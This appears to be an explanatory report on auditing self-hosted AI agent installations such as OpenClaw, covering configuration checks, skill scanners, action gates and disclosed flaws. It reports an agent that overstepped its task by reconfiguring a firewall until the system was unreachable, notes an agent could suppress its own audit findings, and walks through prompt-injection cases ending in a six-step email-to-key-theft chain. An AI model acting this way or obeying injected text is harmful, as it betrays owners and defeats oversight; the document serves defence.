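# Security auditing add-ons for AI agent installations: what configuration checkers and behavioural guardrails can and cannot protect against

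## Agent installations and the add-ons that check them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Many people use agents that a company hosts. Others install the agent themselves, on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine, and connect it to their own accounts. Each such *agent installation* consists of the software on that machine and its settings, credentials, tools, skills, channels and stored memory. Two people who install the same program can face very different risks if one lets the agent read a calendar and the other gives it a command line, a mailbox and a folder of passwords. Security add-ons are meant to find or limit those risks. They range from commands that read the settings to plugins that stop an action just before it happens.

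OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is the most closely studied case. Software developer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's revision history: Warelay on 24 November 2025, then Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and OpenClaw from 30 January 2026. The AI company Anthropic had objected to the pun on the name of its model, Claude. When the project announced its final name, it reported more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) later put the figure above 330,000. In February 2026, Steinberger said he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

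Unlike a chatbot, OpenClaw works directly with its owner's accounts and files. Fortune (2026) describes an "always on" program that manages email and controls web browsers from the owner's machine. A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas OpenClaw acts by itself and with the owner's authority. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, reach network services and, given a channel, message anyone. By default, the set-up assumes a single trusted operator and runs commands on the host machine without an approval prompt, which the project regards as a deliberate convenience. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* quotes Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, as saying that such agents "inherit your privileges".

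### The parts of an installation

An OpenClaw installation is built around one long-running process, the *Gateway*, which receives messages, runs the agent and gives it access to tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* allows one Gateway per host, which manages every messaging connection and by default accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. The messaging services, such as Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack, are the agent's *channels*. Phones and other computers can join as *nodes*, which give the agent additional commands, such as taking a picture or recording the screen. The language model is replaceable. The owner picks a provider, and the Gateway sends text to the model and receives text or requests for action in return.

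Owners can extend the agent with tools, skills and plugins. OpenClaw's *Overview* defines a *tool* as a function that the model can call, such as one that runs a command, edits a file or sends a message. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a kind of task with the tools the agent already has. Some skills ship with the software, and the owner can write others or download them from ClawHub, the project's public registry. A *plugin* is code that runs inside or beside the agent software, and it can add tools, channels, model providers or skills. Plugin code runs whether or not a model has read it, unlike a skill's instructions, which take effect only through the model that reads them.

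*Hook* is the most overloaded term. OpenClaw's *Hooks* distinguishes three systems that share the name. Internal hooks are small scripts that run on events in the Gateway, such as the start of a new conversation. Plugin hooks let a plugin intercept prompts, tool calls and replies. Webhooks let an outside service start work by sending the Gateway an HTTP request, the kind a browser makes.

The installation also stores memory and credentials. Its *memory* consists of past conversations and text files that the agent loads when it starts work. OpenClaw recognises a fixed set of names for these files, including `AGENTS.md` for standing instructions and `MEMORY.md` for things to remember. Its *credentials* include the keys for the model provider, the logins for each channel and any passwords the skills need. Many of them are in ordinary files in the Gateway's state folder. According to OpenClaw's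 *Skills*, the Gateway can also place a skill's secrets in the host process for one turn without passing them into the *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs an action can reach.

When the owner sends a message, the Gateway checks that this sender may talk to the agent and assigns the message to a session. It then assembles the model's *context*, which is all the text the model receives for this turn: standing instructions, memory, skills, the conversation so far and the definitions of the available tools. OpenClaw applies its tool policy at this point, so the model never receives the definition of a tool that the settings forbid. The model responds with text or a request to call a tool, which plugins can examine before the tool runs. The tool runs on the host, on a node or in a sandbox, and its output goes back into the context for the model to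 use in choosing the next step. The loop continues until the model writes a final reply. Web pages and emails enter the context as tool output or incoming events, so the model receives them as ordinary text alongside the owner's instructions.

### Four kinds of trouble

Some installations are dangerous because of how their owners set them up. If an owner adds the agent to a group chat, lets every member give it orders and leaves it a shell without a sandbox, any member can run commands on the owner's machine without breaking in. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority over those tools. OpenClaw's own threat model describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Whether a setting is a *risky setting* depends on the people and content that can reach the agent. The same shell may be a reasonable choice for an agent that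 answers to one careful person.

A *malicious skill* comes from outside, and the owner installs it in good faith. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in February 2026 the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 skills on ClawHub that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and whose instructions led users to run commands that installed password-stealing software. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation told owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. The advice is sound because skills have broad access to the local system, as Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out. OpenClaw lets an owner restrict which skills an agent sees, but this does not restrict what the agent can do through a shell, which has separate limits or none.

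An *unsafe workflow* is a sequence of individually permitted steps that together can cause harm, even without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received a basic request for a security diagnosis. Without asking for confirmation, it changed the firewall and restarted services until the system was unreachable. Each call had a local justification. This is a case study, so it shows that an agent can drift this way but not how often that happens.

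*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places where the agent will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an owner asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the agent to disclose information from its context. In a demonstration by Deng and colleagues, a web page with such text made the agent print a string chosen by the attacker instead of the answer the user wanted. That output was harmless, but the same loss of control would be dangerous in an agent with a shell. The effect can also persist. In another of their tests, a false rule planted in the agent's memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions.

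The categories overlap. A malicious skill may contain only text written to mislead the model, which is very close to prompt injection. However, the owner installs a skill deliberately, when somebody could inspect it, whereas an injected email or web page arrives while the agent is working. A risky setting can also affect how much damage the other kinds of problem do. OpenClaw's maintainers assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past an access check, a policy or the sandbox. This is a defensible way to run a bug tracker, but it means that a short list of open vulnerabilities is not evidence that prompt injection is rare.

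### Four kinds of add-on

The add-ons divide by what they inspect.

| Add-on | What it inspects | When it works | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit | Settings at rest, file permissions, exposure | When the operator runs it | Report findings and repair some of them |
| Skill scanner | A skill's text and files | Usually before installation | Label the skill, warn or block the installation |
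| Written rules | The model's context, with the model as the only reader | On every turn | Influence what the model chooses |
| Action gate | Each action the agent attempts | Just before the action runs | Allow, block or hold for approval |

A *configuration audit* compares an installation with a list of known risky states. Each item it reports is a *finding*, which may or may not be a real problem. OpenClaw has a built-in audit, which the owner runs with `openclaw security audit`. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the basic command reads settings and files without loading the code of installed plugins. A deeper mode also queries the running Gateway and runs checks that plugins supply. A repair option tightens file permissions and closes some open group chats, but it does not change passwords, tools, network exposure or installed skills.

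A *skill scanner* checks a skill's text and files for signs that it is malicious or risky. ClawHub runs these checks and shows the results on the skill's page before installation. The resulting label, such as "clean" or "malicious", is the *registry verdict*. Owners can add their own check by having OpenClaw run a local policy command before each installation. If the command doesn't return a valid decision, the installation stops.

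*Behavioural guardrails* are controls on what an agent does while it runs, and the term covers two very different mechanisms. One is *written rules*, which are safety instructions in the model's context, typically lines in a file such as `AGENTS.md` that tell the agent to ask before deleting anything. No separate program enforces these rules. The model reads them along with the user's request and the contents of the last web page, and it may not follow them.

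An *action gate* is code outside the model that can stop a tool call before it runs. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, when the model requests a tool call, OpenClaw passes the tool's name and parameters to any plugin registered for that event. The plugin can let the call through, change its parameters, block it, or pause the run and ask the user. If the user never answers, the call does not run. GuardClaw, a third-party plugin, uses this hook to send each call to a scoring service. Its documentation contrasts blocking with monitoring, which observes events only after they have happened. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an equivalent hook that can stop a tool call before it runs.

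The owner of an agent installation has to trust the gate itself. OpenClaw runs plugin hooks inside its own process. Hermes Agent, a comparable agent from Nous Research, runs hooks that the owner places in the right folder with the gateway's credentials and without a sandbox, according to the company's *Event Hooks*. A security plugin from an unknown author may therefore be a larger risk than the skill it is supposed to catch.

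All these tools can base their reports only on what they read. If two installations are identical in everything a tool reads, the tool must give the same report on both, even if one of them is sending its owner's mail to a stranger at that moment. More rules or better engineering won't change this unless the tool also reads something that differs between the two installations. For example, OpenClaw's listing of internal hooks checks whether a hook's requirements are met and the settings enable it, but not whether the running Gateway has loaded it. A hook can therefore appear as "ready" without ever having been loaded. OpenClaw recommends looking for the hook's actual effect, such as a new line in its log.

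An audit describes the settings only as they were when it ran, and a scanner's verdict covers only the version of the skill that it scanned. A tool can also miss a problem when it reads the right thing, because even a gate that receives every command needs a rule to tell harmful commands from safe ones.

### An example installation

In a hypothetical installation, one person, the operator, runs OpenClaw on a home server and talks to it over Telegram. OpenClaw is set to accept Telegram messages only from the operator's account. A mail webhook passes each incoming email to the agent, which sends a summary to Telegram. The agent has shell access with the sandbox off, so its commands run directly on the server with the operator's permissions. The API keys, which programs use as passwords for online services, are stored in files on the disk. The operator has also installed a calendar skill for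 appointments that a community member published on ClawHub.

This installation is exposed to every kind of trouble. Giving the agent unrestricted shell access with keys stored on disk is a risky setting. File permissions help little, because they keep out other users of the server, but the agent's commands run as the operator, who needs access to the keys. The calendar skill could be malicious, or could become malicious with an update. A request to tidy up duplicate appointments could turn into an unsafe workflow if the agent deletes a recurring meeting and the calendar service notifies every guest. Anyone who knows the operator's email address can send a prompt injection, because the mail hook passes the text of emails to the agent. The Telegram restriction doesn't prevent this, since the attacker never needs to talk to the agent directly.

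Suppose such an email leads the agent to read the key files and send them away. A configuration audit gives the same report before and after, because no setting or file permission has changed. The skill scanner examined a calendar skill, which played no part in the attack. A written rule against obeying emails is in the context alongside the email, and whether the agent follows it depends on the model. Only an action gate receives the command before it runs, but a command that reads a file can look the same whether the operator or a stranger's email prompted it. OpenClaw gives the gate some information about who started the run, but that field may be empty for automated work, and the documentation tells gate authors to decide explicitly whether to allow such runs. In the example installation, a gate could refuse shell commands in every run the mail hook starts without stopping the summaries.

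## Running a configuration audit and repairing what it finds

A configuration audit can find settings that would give an attacker an easier way in, but it cannot detect the email attack on the example installation. Every finding in OpenClaw's built-in audit has a severity (info, warn or critical) and a fixed identifier, such as `gateway.bind_no_auth` for a Gateway that accepts connections from the network without a password or token. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists over a hundred of these identifiers, usually with the setting to change, and notes that the list is not exhaustive.

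### What each mode reads

The plain command only reads settings and files. If a setting refers to a secret stored elsewhere, the audit tries to look it up. If the lookup fails, the audit notes this in the report and continues. The command also checks the version of Node, the program that runs OpenClaw's code, but only for the copy running the audit. OpenClaw warns that the Gateway may run on another copy, which the owner has to upgrade separately.

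`--deep` queries the Gateway, runs the plugins' own checks, and scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns. The scan covers up to 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. When it reaches a limit, it issues a warning, which means that some files were not scanned, not that it found dangerous code. The catalogue lists only two findings for the Gateway query, a failed check and login details that the audit could not look up, and neither describes a weakness in the Gateway.

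`--json` prints the report as JSON, which other programs can read. An owner can save it, compare it with the next one or filter it for critical findings. `--fix` makes a small set of repairs and then runs the audit, so its report describes the installation after the repairs. It is better to run the plain command first and keep the report, because some of the problems that `--fix` removes need follow-up that it does not do.

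### What the checks look for

Many checks concern who can give the agent orders. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, each channel that accepts direct messages has a policy for unknown senders. Under the default, `pairing`, a stranger receives a code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Under `open`, anyone can talk to the agent, and the audit reports this as critical. The audit also checks combinations of settings, and it reports a further finding if an open channel leads to an agent with an unsandboxed shell. With that combination, a stranger who finds the bot's account could ask it to read out a file.

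A list of approved senders can also fail if OpenClaw matches people by display name. An attacker can take an approved person's name on a service where users choose their own. The audit flags lists that rely on names, email addresses or tags instead of stable account identifiers. It also warns when several people's direct messages share one session, because one sender could then ask the agent what another had told it.

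The most serious webhook finding, which the audit reports as critical, is a webhook token that is also the Gateway's login secret. Outside services use the webhook token to identify themselves when they send events, so the owner has to give it to them. If a service leaks a shared token, anyone who finds it can log in to the Gateway, whereas a separate token would only let them submit events. The audit also checks for short tokens and for callers that are allowed to choose which agent or conversation receives their text.

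The sandbox and tool checks often find protections that the owner believes are working but that have no effect. For example, an owner might block the agent's file-writing tools to protect a folder of notes but leave it a shell, which can also write files. An instruction hidden in a web page could then make the agent overwrite the notes with a shell command. The audit also reports sandbox settings that do nothing because the sandbox is off, and ineffective entries in the lists of forbidden commands for connected phones and other nodes. These lists match only exact command names, such as `system.run`, so an entry meant to catch words inside a shell command never applies.

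Network checks look for ways to reach the Gateway from outside. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the project's container images expose the Gateway by default, unlike an ordinary installation. If an exposed Gateway has no authentication, an attacker can call its tools directly over HTTP without tricking the model. Even a Gateway limited to local connections can be open to outsiders if the owner puts it behind a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside requests, because the forwarded requests can appear to come from the same machine. The audit therefore reports missing authentication as critical in both cases.

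The plain audit checks how the owner installed plugins, for example whether the installation record fixes a version and whether the installed copy still matches it. It also warns if the owner has not listed which plugins may load.

A last group covers *dangerous flags*, settings that deliberately turn off a protection, for instance during an emergency or for debugging. OpenClaw does not regard enabling one as a vulnerability, but the audit reports each enabled flag. GitLab's *GHSA-3cvx-236h-m9fj* (2026), a security advisory, illustrates the risk. In affected releases, a flag that allowed insecure logins to the Control UI, the Gateway's browser-based control page, could let an attacker gain operator access without the device approval that OpenClaw normally requires. The attack also required a leaked credential and a Gateway that the owner had exposed over unencrypted HTTP. OpenClaw has since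 fixed the flaw, but an owner who had removed the flag in response to the audit would have been protected before the fix.

OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* gives an order for dealing with a long report. Open channels that lead to tools come first, followed by public network exposure, remote control of the browser, file permissions, plugins and finally the choice of model. Findings that a stranger can exploit therefore come before those that require an account on the machine. This order is a better guide than severity alone, because the catalogue gives the same critical rating to a settings file that other local users can read and an agent that anyone on the internet can message.

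### What the fix mode changes

`--fix` makes two kinds of change:

- **Group policies.** It changes a group policy of `open` to `allowlist`, including the policies of separate accounts on supported channels. For WhatsApp, it also fills the new group list from the stored list of approved senders, if that list exists and the settings do not already define one.
- **File permissions.** It restricts the state folder, the settings file, any files that the settings include, and common sensitive files such as credentials and the agent's database, so that only the owner's account can read or change them. On Windows it resets the equivalent access lists.

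The fix mode doesn't replace tokens, passwords or API keys, so any that somebody has already copied stay valid. It doesn't disable any tools, including the shell and scheduled jobs, and it doesn't remove or rewrite plugins and skills. It also doesn't change the Gateway's listening address, authentication or other exposure settings. It leaves a direct-message policy of `open` unchanged, so an agent that anyone can message will still answer anyone after the repair, even though OpenClaw's own order of priority puts this among the first problems to fix.

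The documentation is inconsistent about some details. The catalogue marks log-file permissions as repairable, but the command's description does not include them. For the WhatsApp list, the description refers to a stored file of approved senders, but OpenClaw's pairing documentation places current approvals in a database, and OpenClaw's migration command removes the old files after importing them. It is unclear whether `--fix` can still fill the list after migration. If it can't, the repair may leave a WhatsApp group with no approved senders, so an owner should test the group afterwards.

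Closing a group is not always an improvement either. OpenClaw describes an open policy as normal for a private room whose members the owner trusts, such as a family chat. The fix mode has no information about who is in a room, so it closes these rooms too.

### Hiding accepted findings

An owner who accepts a finding can *suppress* it. A suppression specifies one identifier, optionally with some words from the finding's title or details, and can include a reason. The audit then removes matching findings from its summary and main list but keeps them under a separate heading in the JSON report. Each dangerous flag produces its own finding, so an owner can accept one flag without hiding the others.

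Whenever suppressions exist, the report includes an info finding to disclose them, and no suppression can remove it. Without this notice, a report with suppressed findings would look the same as one for an installation with nothing wrong. The reader may not have written the suppressions, or may have written them months earlier for an agent with fewer tools.

The agent itself could also write the filter. OpenClaw applies its ordinary approval policy to an agent's shell commands that change suppressions, so an agent that can run shell commands without approval can also change suppressions without it. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation described a separate approval requirement, but exempted installations with an unrestricted shell and prompts turned off. The agent in the example installation could have added a suppression under either rule. The notice shows that a filter exists,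 but the owner still has to read the hidden findings to judge whether the filter is sensible.

### Auditing the example installation

What the audit reports for the home server depends on details that the example has so far left open. Suppose the mail program runs on the same server, so the Gateway can stay limited to local connections, with a long random token. The operator used this token for the mail hook too, pasted it into the settings file, and did not specify a default session or a list of permitted agents for the hook. Other accounts on the server can read the state folder and the settings file. The model is a large hosted one, and the operator has not added any plugins. The documented checks then lead to these findings:

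| Finding | Severity | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fs.state_dir.perms_readable` | warn | Other accounts can read the state folder | `--fix` |
| `fs.config.perms_world_readable` | critical | Every account can read the settings | `--fix` |
| `hooks.token_reuse_gateway_token` | critical | The hook shares the Gateway's token | By hand |
| `config.secrets.hooks_token_in_config` | warn | The hook token is plain text in the settings | By hand |
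| `hooks.default_session_key_unset` | warn | Each email starts a new session | By hand |
| `hooks.allowed_agent_ids_unrestricted` | warn or critical | The hook can reach any agent | By hand |
| `tools.exec.security_full_configured` | warn or critical | The shell runs without restriction | By hand, or accept |

The documentation is unclear on whether the shell finding appears. The catalogue links it to owners explicitly setting full shell access or turning off approval prompts. But full access is also OpenClaw's default, and the catalogue doesn't explicitly cover owners who have left the default unchanged. OpenClaw describes the finding as a warning about an installation's general posture, "not proof of a bug". The rest of this example assumes that the finding appears.

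Several of the installation's main risks have no entry in the catalogue. No listed check covers a sandbox that is simply off; the nearest ones also require unused sandbox settings, an open channel or a small model with web access. The audit checks who else can read the API keys but has no listed finding for keys that the agent itself can read. Its exposure checks use the policies for direct messages and groups, which are both closed here, but anyone can email the agent. A more general check looks for signs that several people can reach the agent. The documentation does not mention a mail hook among these signs, but it only gives examples, so a real audit might still report one.

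A deep audit would also scan the calendar skill. OpenClaw describes this as a scan of code and installer information, without mentioning the skill's written instructions. If the skill consists only of instructions, the scan may have very little to examine.

The operator now runs `--fix`, which restricts access to the state folder and the settings file. Both permission findings disappear, but any account on the server could have copied the Gateway's token while the file was readable, and a copy would still work. The next report will not show this risk, because the audit checks only current permissions. The operator has to remember the earlier finding and replace every secret that was in the file.

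For the hook, `openclaw doctor --fix` replaces the reused token with a new one, which the operator then enters in the mail program. To remove the plain-text warning as well, the operator moves the new token into an environment variable (a named value that the system supplies to the program) and leaves only a reference to it in the settings. The audit accepts the reference if it is the setting's entire value.

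The safer way to specify the permitted agents is to create a second agent that only summarises mail and restrict the hook to it. The operator could list the existing agent instead, but emails would then still reach an agent with shell access. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* has settings that suit the mail-summarising agent. They give its tools a messaging profile and deny command execution, file access and automation.

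This improvement causes a new finding. By default, agents on the same Gateway can access each other's sessions, and the audit raises this from info to warn when one of them has its own tool restrictions. The warning is justified because the agent with the shell could read the mail agent's conversations, including any hostile text. Two more settings from the same baseline remove the finding by limiting each agent to its own sessions and turning off access between agents.

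The remaining two findings are a matter of judgement. Setting a default session for the hook would clear the first, but if all emails share a session that keeps its history, text from a malicious email could still be in the context when the next one arrives. An operator who wants each email to start afresh might reasonably suppress this finding. The shell finding is also acceptable if the operator needs an unrestricted shell and only the operator's own messages trigger the agent that has it. The operator suppresses both findings and records the reasons.

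The next report has no active warnings and two info items, one summarising the installation's exposure and one listing the suppressions. This means the settings and files the audit read matched none of its checks except the two whose findings the operator chose to accept. The installation is now safer, mainly because emails no longer go straight to an agent with shell access.

But the report would still be clean if the operator forwarded a suspicious email to the agent with shell access and asked what it meant. OpenClaw warns that content from another person can influence a run that the owner starts, because its sender-based controls check only who made the request. The mail agent can also still send messages. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent with the messaging tool write to other conversations and services, so a malicious email could lead it to send a private summary to the wrong person.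 Separate settings can restrict where it can send messages, but the catalogue lists no finding for omitting them.

### What SecureClaw adds

Third-party auditors run further checks. SecureClaw, an open-source tool from the security company Adversa AI, combines a plugin with a skill that also gives the model behavioural rules. Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* reports 55 audit checks. Adversa AI has described more than 51 checks and five hardening modules, while its product page offers a "full security audit" with more than 25 checks. The numbers may refer to different versions or components, and they are a poor measure of quality, since one check for an open channel can matter more than ten for file permissions.

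Much of SecureClaw repeats the built-in audit. According to Adversa AI's *SecureClaw*, it examines the Gateway's network address, authentication, file permissions, sandbox and direct-message policy. It also searches for plain-text API keys outside their intended file, checks for cost limits and known vulnerable versions, and combines the results in a score from 0 to 100. The key search would be useful on the example server, where the built-in audit checks only the permissions on the key files. The score is less useful, because an installation with a serious finding can still score well.

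SecureClaw can also detect changes to the agent's standing instructions. It records a *hash* of each of five files, including `AGENTS.md`. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents do. SecureClaw compares the files with these hashes every 12 hours. The built-in audit checks who may write to files but has no listed check for whether their text has changed. Adversa AI promises that owners will know about tampering "within minutes", which seems inconsistent with a check every 12 hours. The five files also do not include `MEMORY.md`, where an attacker could plant a false rule that persists across sessions. A changed hash does not show whether the owner or an attacker made the edit. If an attacker changed a file before SecureClaw recorded its first hash, later checks will not detect that change.

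SecureClaw's repairs go further than OpenClaw's. Its hardening modules can restrict the Gateway to local connections, which `--fix` never does, and Adversa AI says the tool makes a backup before every change. ClawHub's review of the skill found that the hardening script edits OpenClaw's settings, adds directives on privacy and injection to `SOUL.md`, another of the agent's instruction files, and inserts entries into `TOOLS.md` and `AGENTS.md`. The review judged this consistent with the tool's purpose but intrusive, because the changes could alter the agent's behaviour without the owner approving each one. An owner should read the script before running it and compare the files afterwards.

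Adversa AI's coverage claims also need some caution. Its page marks many past incidents as "covered", which means that the company has matched a countermeasure to each one. The company does not report how many attacks the checks catch. The page also lists no supply-chain scanning for OpenClaw's own tools, although the deep audit now scans plugin and skill code.

### False alarms

Many of the findings in a long audit report can be false positives. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw with agent-audit, a tool from the same research group that looks for security problems in source code without running it. The scan produced 680 raw findings, of which the tool automatically classed 615 (90.4 per cent) as likely false positives. Most of these concerned the wide privileges that the project deliberately grants OpenClaw's extensions because it expects owners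 to install only plugins they trust.

Of the 65 findings that remained, Nian and colleagues list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. Fifty-eight concerned exposed credentials, including direct access to the macOS password store. Nian and colleagues attribute these to OpenClaw's role as a personal assistant that works with the system's credential stores, so even a correct finding may concern something the owner wants. The other seven concerned code execution. One was a community skill whose definition would download a script from the internet and run it immediately, which is more serious than most of the 615.

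The 90.4 per cent is the share that the tool's own triage set aside, not a measured error rate. The paper does not report a manual check of those 615, some of which could be real problems. The figure also doesn't apply to `openclaw security audit`, which reads the settings of one installation rather than the source code of the whole project. Still, in both tools a rule can detect a broad privilege but not whether the owner meant to grant it. The clearest example in the built-in audit is the shell finding, which flags the project's own default.

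False alarms lead owners to skim reports. An owner facing 680 findings may miss the skill that downloads and runs a script, or suppress every finding under one identifier to shorten the list. Narrow suppressions with a recorded reason take longer to write, but they keep later reports short enough to read.

### When to repeat an audit

OpenClaw advises running the audit after any change to the settings and before exposing the Gateway to a network. It also recommends a deep audit after each change to the Gateway's exposure or to a reverse proxy. Another deep audit makes sense after installing or updating a plugin or skill, since only the deep mode scans their code. Regular runs are also worthwhile, because the agent or another program can change a setting without the owner's knowledge. The owner can save the JSON report from each of these runs and compare both the active and the suppressed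 findings with the previous ones.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, relies less on repeated audits. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) describes a baseline policy that limits network access and where the agent can write files. NemoClaw applies this policy when it creates the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls*, NemoClaw also compares the configuration with a stored hash at every start. This can reveal changes that OpenClaw's audit has no rule for. However, a risky setting that was already there when NemoClaw computed the hash will pass every time, whereas OpenClaw's audit would report it if the setting is in its catalogue.

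## Software flaws and unsafe workflows that a clean audit leaves in place

A setting protects an installation only if the agent software enforces it. Suppose an owner limits the Gateway to local connections, but a bug lets outsiders in anyway. The settings file still has the right value, so a configuration audit finds nothing wrong. Software without bugs can also be dangerous if the owner has connected its parts in a way that lets a stranger's email cause the agent to run shell commands. Updates fix known bugs. To find dangerous connections, the owner has to work out what the agent reads, what it can do and where it can send the results.

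### A link that gave away the Gateway's token

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in the Control UI, the Gateway's control page, which stored the Gateway's login token in the owner's browser. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, the page also accepted a Gateway address from the link that opened it. It connected to that address as soon as it loaded, without checking it, and sent the stored token. A malicious link could therefore make the page send the token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the owner's real Gateway, change its sandbox and tool policy, and run commands on the machine.

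OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January 2026, a few days before the advisory appeared. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. Every earlier version was vulnerable, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, which credits researchers at DepthFirst with the discovery.

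Correct settings would have done little to stop this attack. Limiting the Gateway to local connections did not help, because the owner's browser made the connection to the attacker. A longer token would not have helped, since the page sent whatever token it had. The attacker could also switch off a sandbox or a strict tool policy, because the token gave permission to change both. The fix was to update. An owner who had opened a suspicious link before updating also needed a new token, because updating does not cancel a stolen one.

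On the home server from the earlier example, the exposure would have depended on whether the operator had ever logged in to the Control UI, which no listed audit check covers. An operator who only used Telegram would have had no stored token for the link to send.

A good setting gave more protection against a flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.25. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* reports that researchers at the security company Oasis found a way for a malicious website to connect to the Gateway on a visitor's computer and guess its password by rapidly trying many possibilities. A correct guess gave the site full control. The attack needed no plugin or skill, and Oasis described the vulnerable Gateway as "running exactly as documented". The home server's long random token would have been impractical to guess, even before the fix.

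GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed by OpenClaw in July 2026, that could send the Gateway's credentials to an address the model had supplied, if that address was on the same machine. This is a narrower problem, because the attacker would need a program on that machine to receive the credentials. It still shows how a software flaw can make prompt injection worse, since text that misleads the model could also determine where a credential goes.

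These are a few of many. According to OpenClaw, the project accumulated 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them, nearly five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. Some of the closed reports may still have merit, given how the maintainers treat reports of prompt injection.

An owner who updates only a few times a year will run software with publicly documented flaws for much of that year. SecureClaw's check for known vulnerable versions can warn of a flaw only after somebody has published it. Owners also have understandable reasons to delay an update. OpenClaw published a post called "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week" about two releases in April 2026, and it has since introduced a long-lived release channel for critical workloads. Owners who choose that channel still have to install its security fixes.

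### What Trail of Bits found in the code

In September 2026, OpenClaw reported the results of a review by the security company Trail of Bits. OpenClaw calls the review a security audit, but it examined the project's code, whereas `openclaw security audit` examines one installation. The review was part of a programme run with OpenAI. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the programme pairs Trail of Bits engineers with open-source maintainers and uses recent AI models to look for bugs. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. The engineers are involved partly because the models also produce plausible false positives, which maintainers have little time to sort out.

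ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's post, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. The reviewers searched with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and people at Trail of Bits checked the results. OpenClaw put the fixes into version 2026.8.1 and, for its long-term support line, version 2026.7.33. An installation on an older release could have many of these flaws even if its audit report is clean.

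Several of the faults followed common patterns. ClawBeat does not describe the individual vulnerabilities, but GitLab's summaries of earlier OpenClaw flaws illustrate the same kinds of mistake.

In one pattern of flaws, permissions did not carry over correctly when one request led to another. OpenClaw lets an owner give a connected device limited rights, for example to send messages but not to approve commands. An earlier flaw let such a device approve a waiting command anyway by sending `/approve` as a chat message. The Gateway handled the message through an internal connection with greater rights and applied those rights instead of the device's own.

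Trail of Bits also found inconsistencies where OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing. If one part of a program blocks a tool under one name and another part runs it under a different name, the block has no effect. OpenClaw once had a related problem with Telegram. It could identify approved senders by username instead of permanent account number, so a stranger who took over an approved username could pass as an approved sender without any change to the owner's list.

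In other cases, the software checked one thing and then did another. In an earlier flaw affecting commands on connected nodes, OpenClaw could compare one version of a command with the list of permitted commands and then run a different version. The beta of its macOS app had a confirmation dialog that displayed only the first 240 characters of a message, although the app would execute all of it. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions before 2026.3.31 in which OpenClaw checked a file's path and read the file in separate steps. If an attacker changed what the path led to between those steps, the agent could read a file outside its sandbox.

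Long-running tasks caused a further problem, because a user's permission may be revoked before the task ends. Suppose the operator of the home server lets a relative use the agent, and the relative starts an hour-long disk search. After ten minutes, the operator removes the relative from the list of approved senders. If the software checked the list only when the search began, the agent works for another fifty minutes and delivers the results to somebody who no longer has access. An audit during that time would read the new list and find nothing wrong with it. The solution is to check permission again during the task, so that a revocation takes effect at once. On a release without the fixes, it is sensible to restart the Gateway after removing anyone's access and to make sure that no old task resumes.

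Changes to the sandbox settings could also fail to take effect. OpenClaw hashed these settings to decide whether to rebuild the sandbox, but at one time the hash ignored the order of certain lists. If an owner changed only the order, OpenClaw could keep using a sandbox with the old settings, even where the order mattered.

### From an email to a shell command

A fully updated installation can still carry out an attacker's instructions without any part of it malfunctioning. Before the operator of the home server created a separate agent for mail, every email went to the agent with shell access. A malicious email could have led to the theft of the API keys as follows:

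1. A stranger writes to the operator's address, and the mail service delivers the message, because anyone may send the operator an email.
2. The mail program passes the text to the Gateway with the correct webhook token. The token identifies the mail program and has nothing to do with who wrote the email.
3. The Gateway starts a session and adds the email to the model's context. OpenClaw labels the text as untrusted, but the model has to read it to write a summary.
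4. An instruction in the email misleads the model, which requests a shell command. The tool policy allows this agent to use the shell.
5. The command runs directly on the server, since the sandbox is off and the operator has not required approval. It reads the key files, which the operator's account is allowed to read.
6. The command sends the keys to an outside address over an ordinary internet connection, which the server allows.

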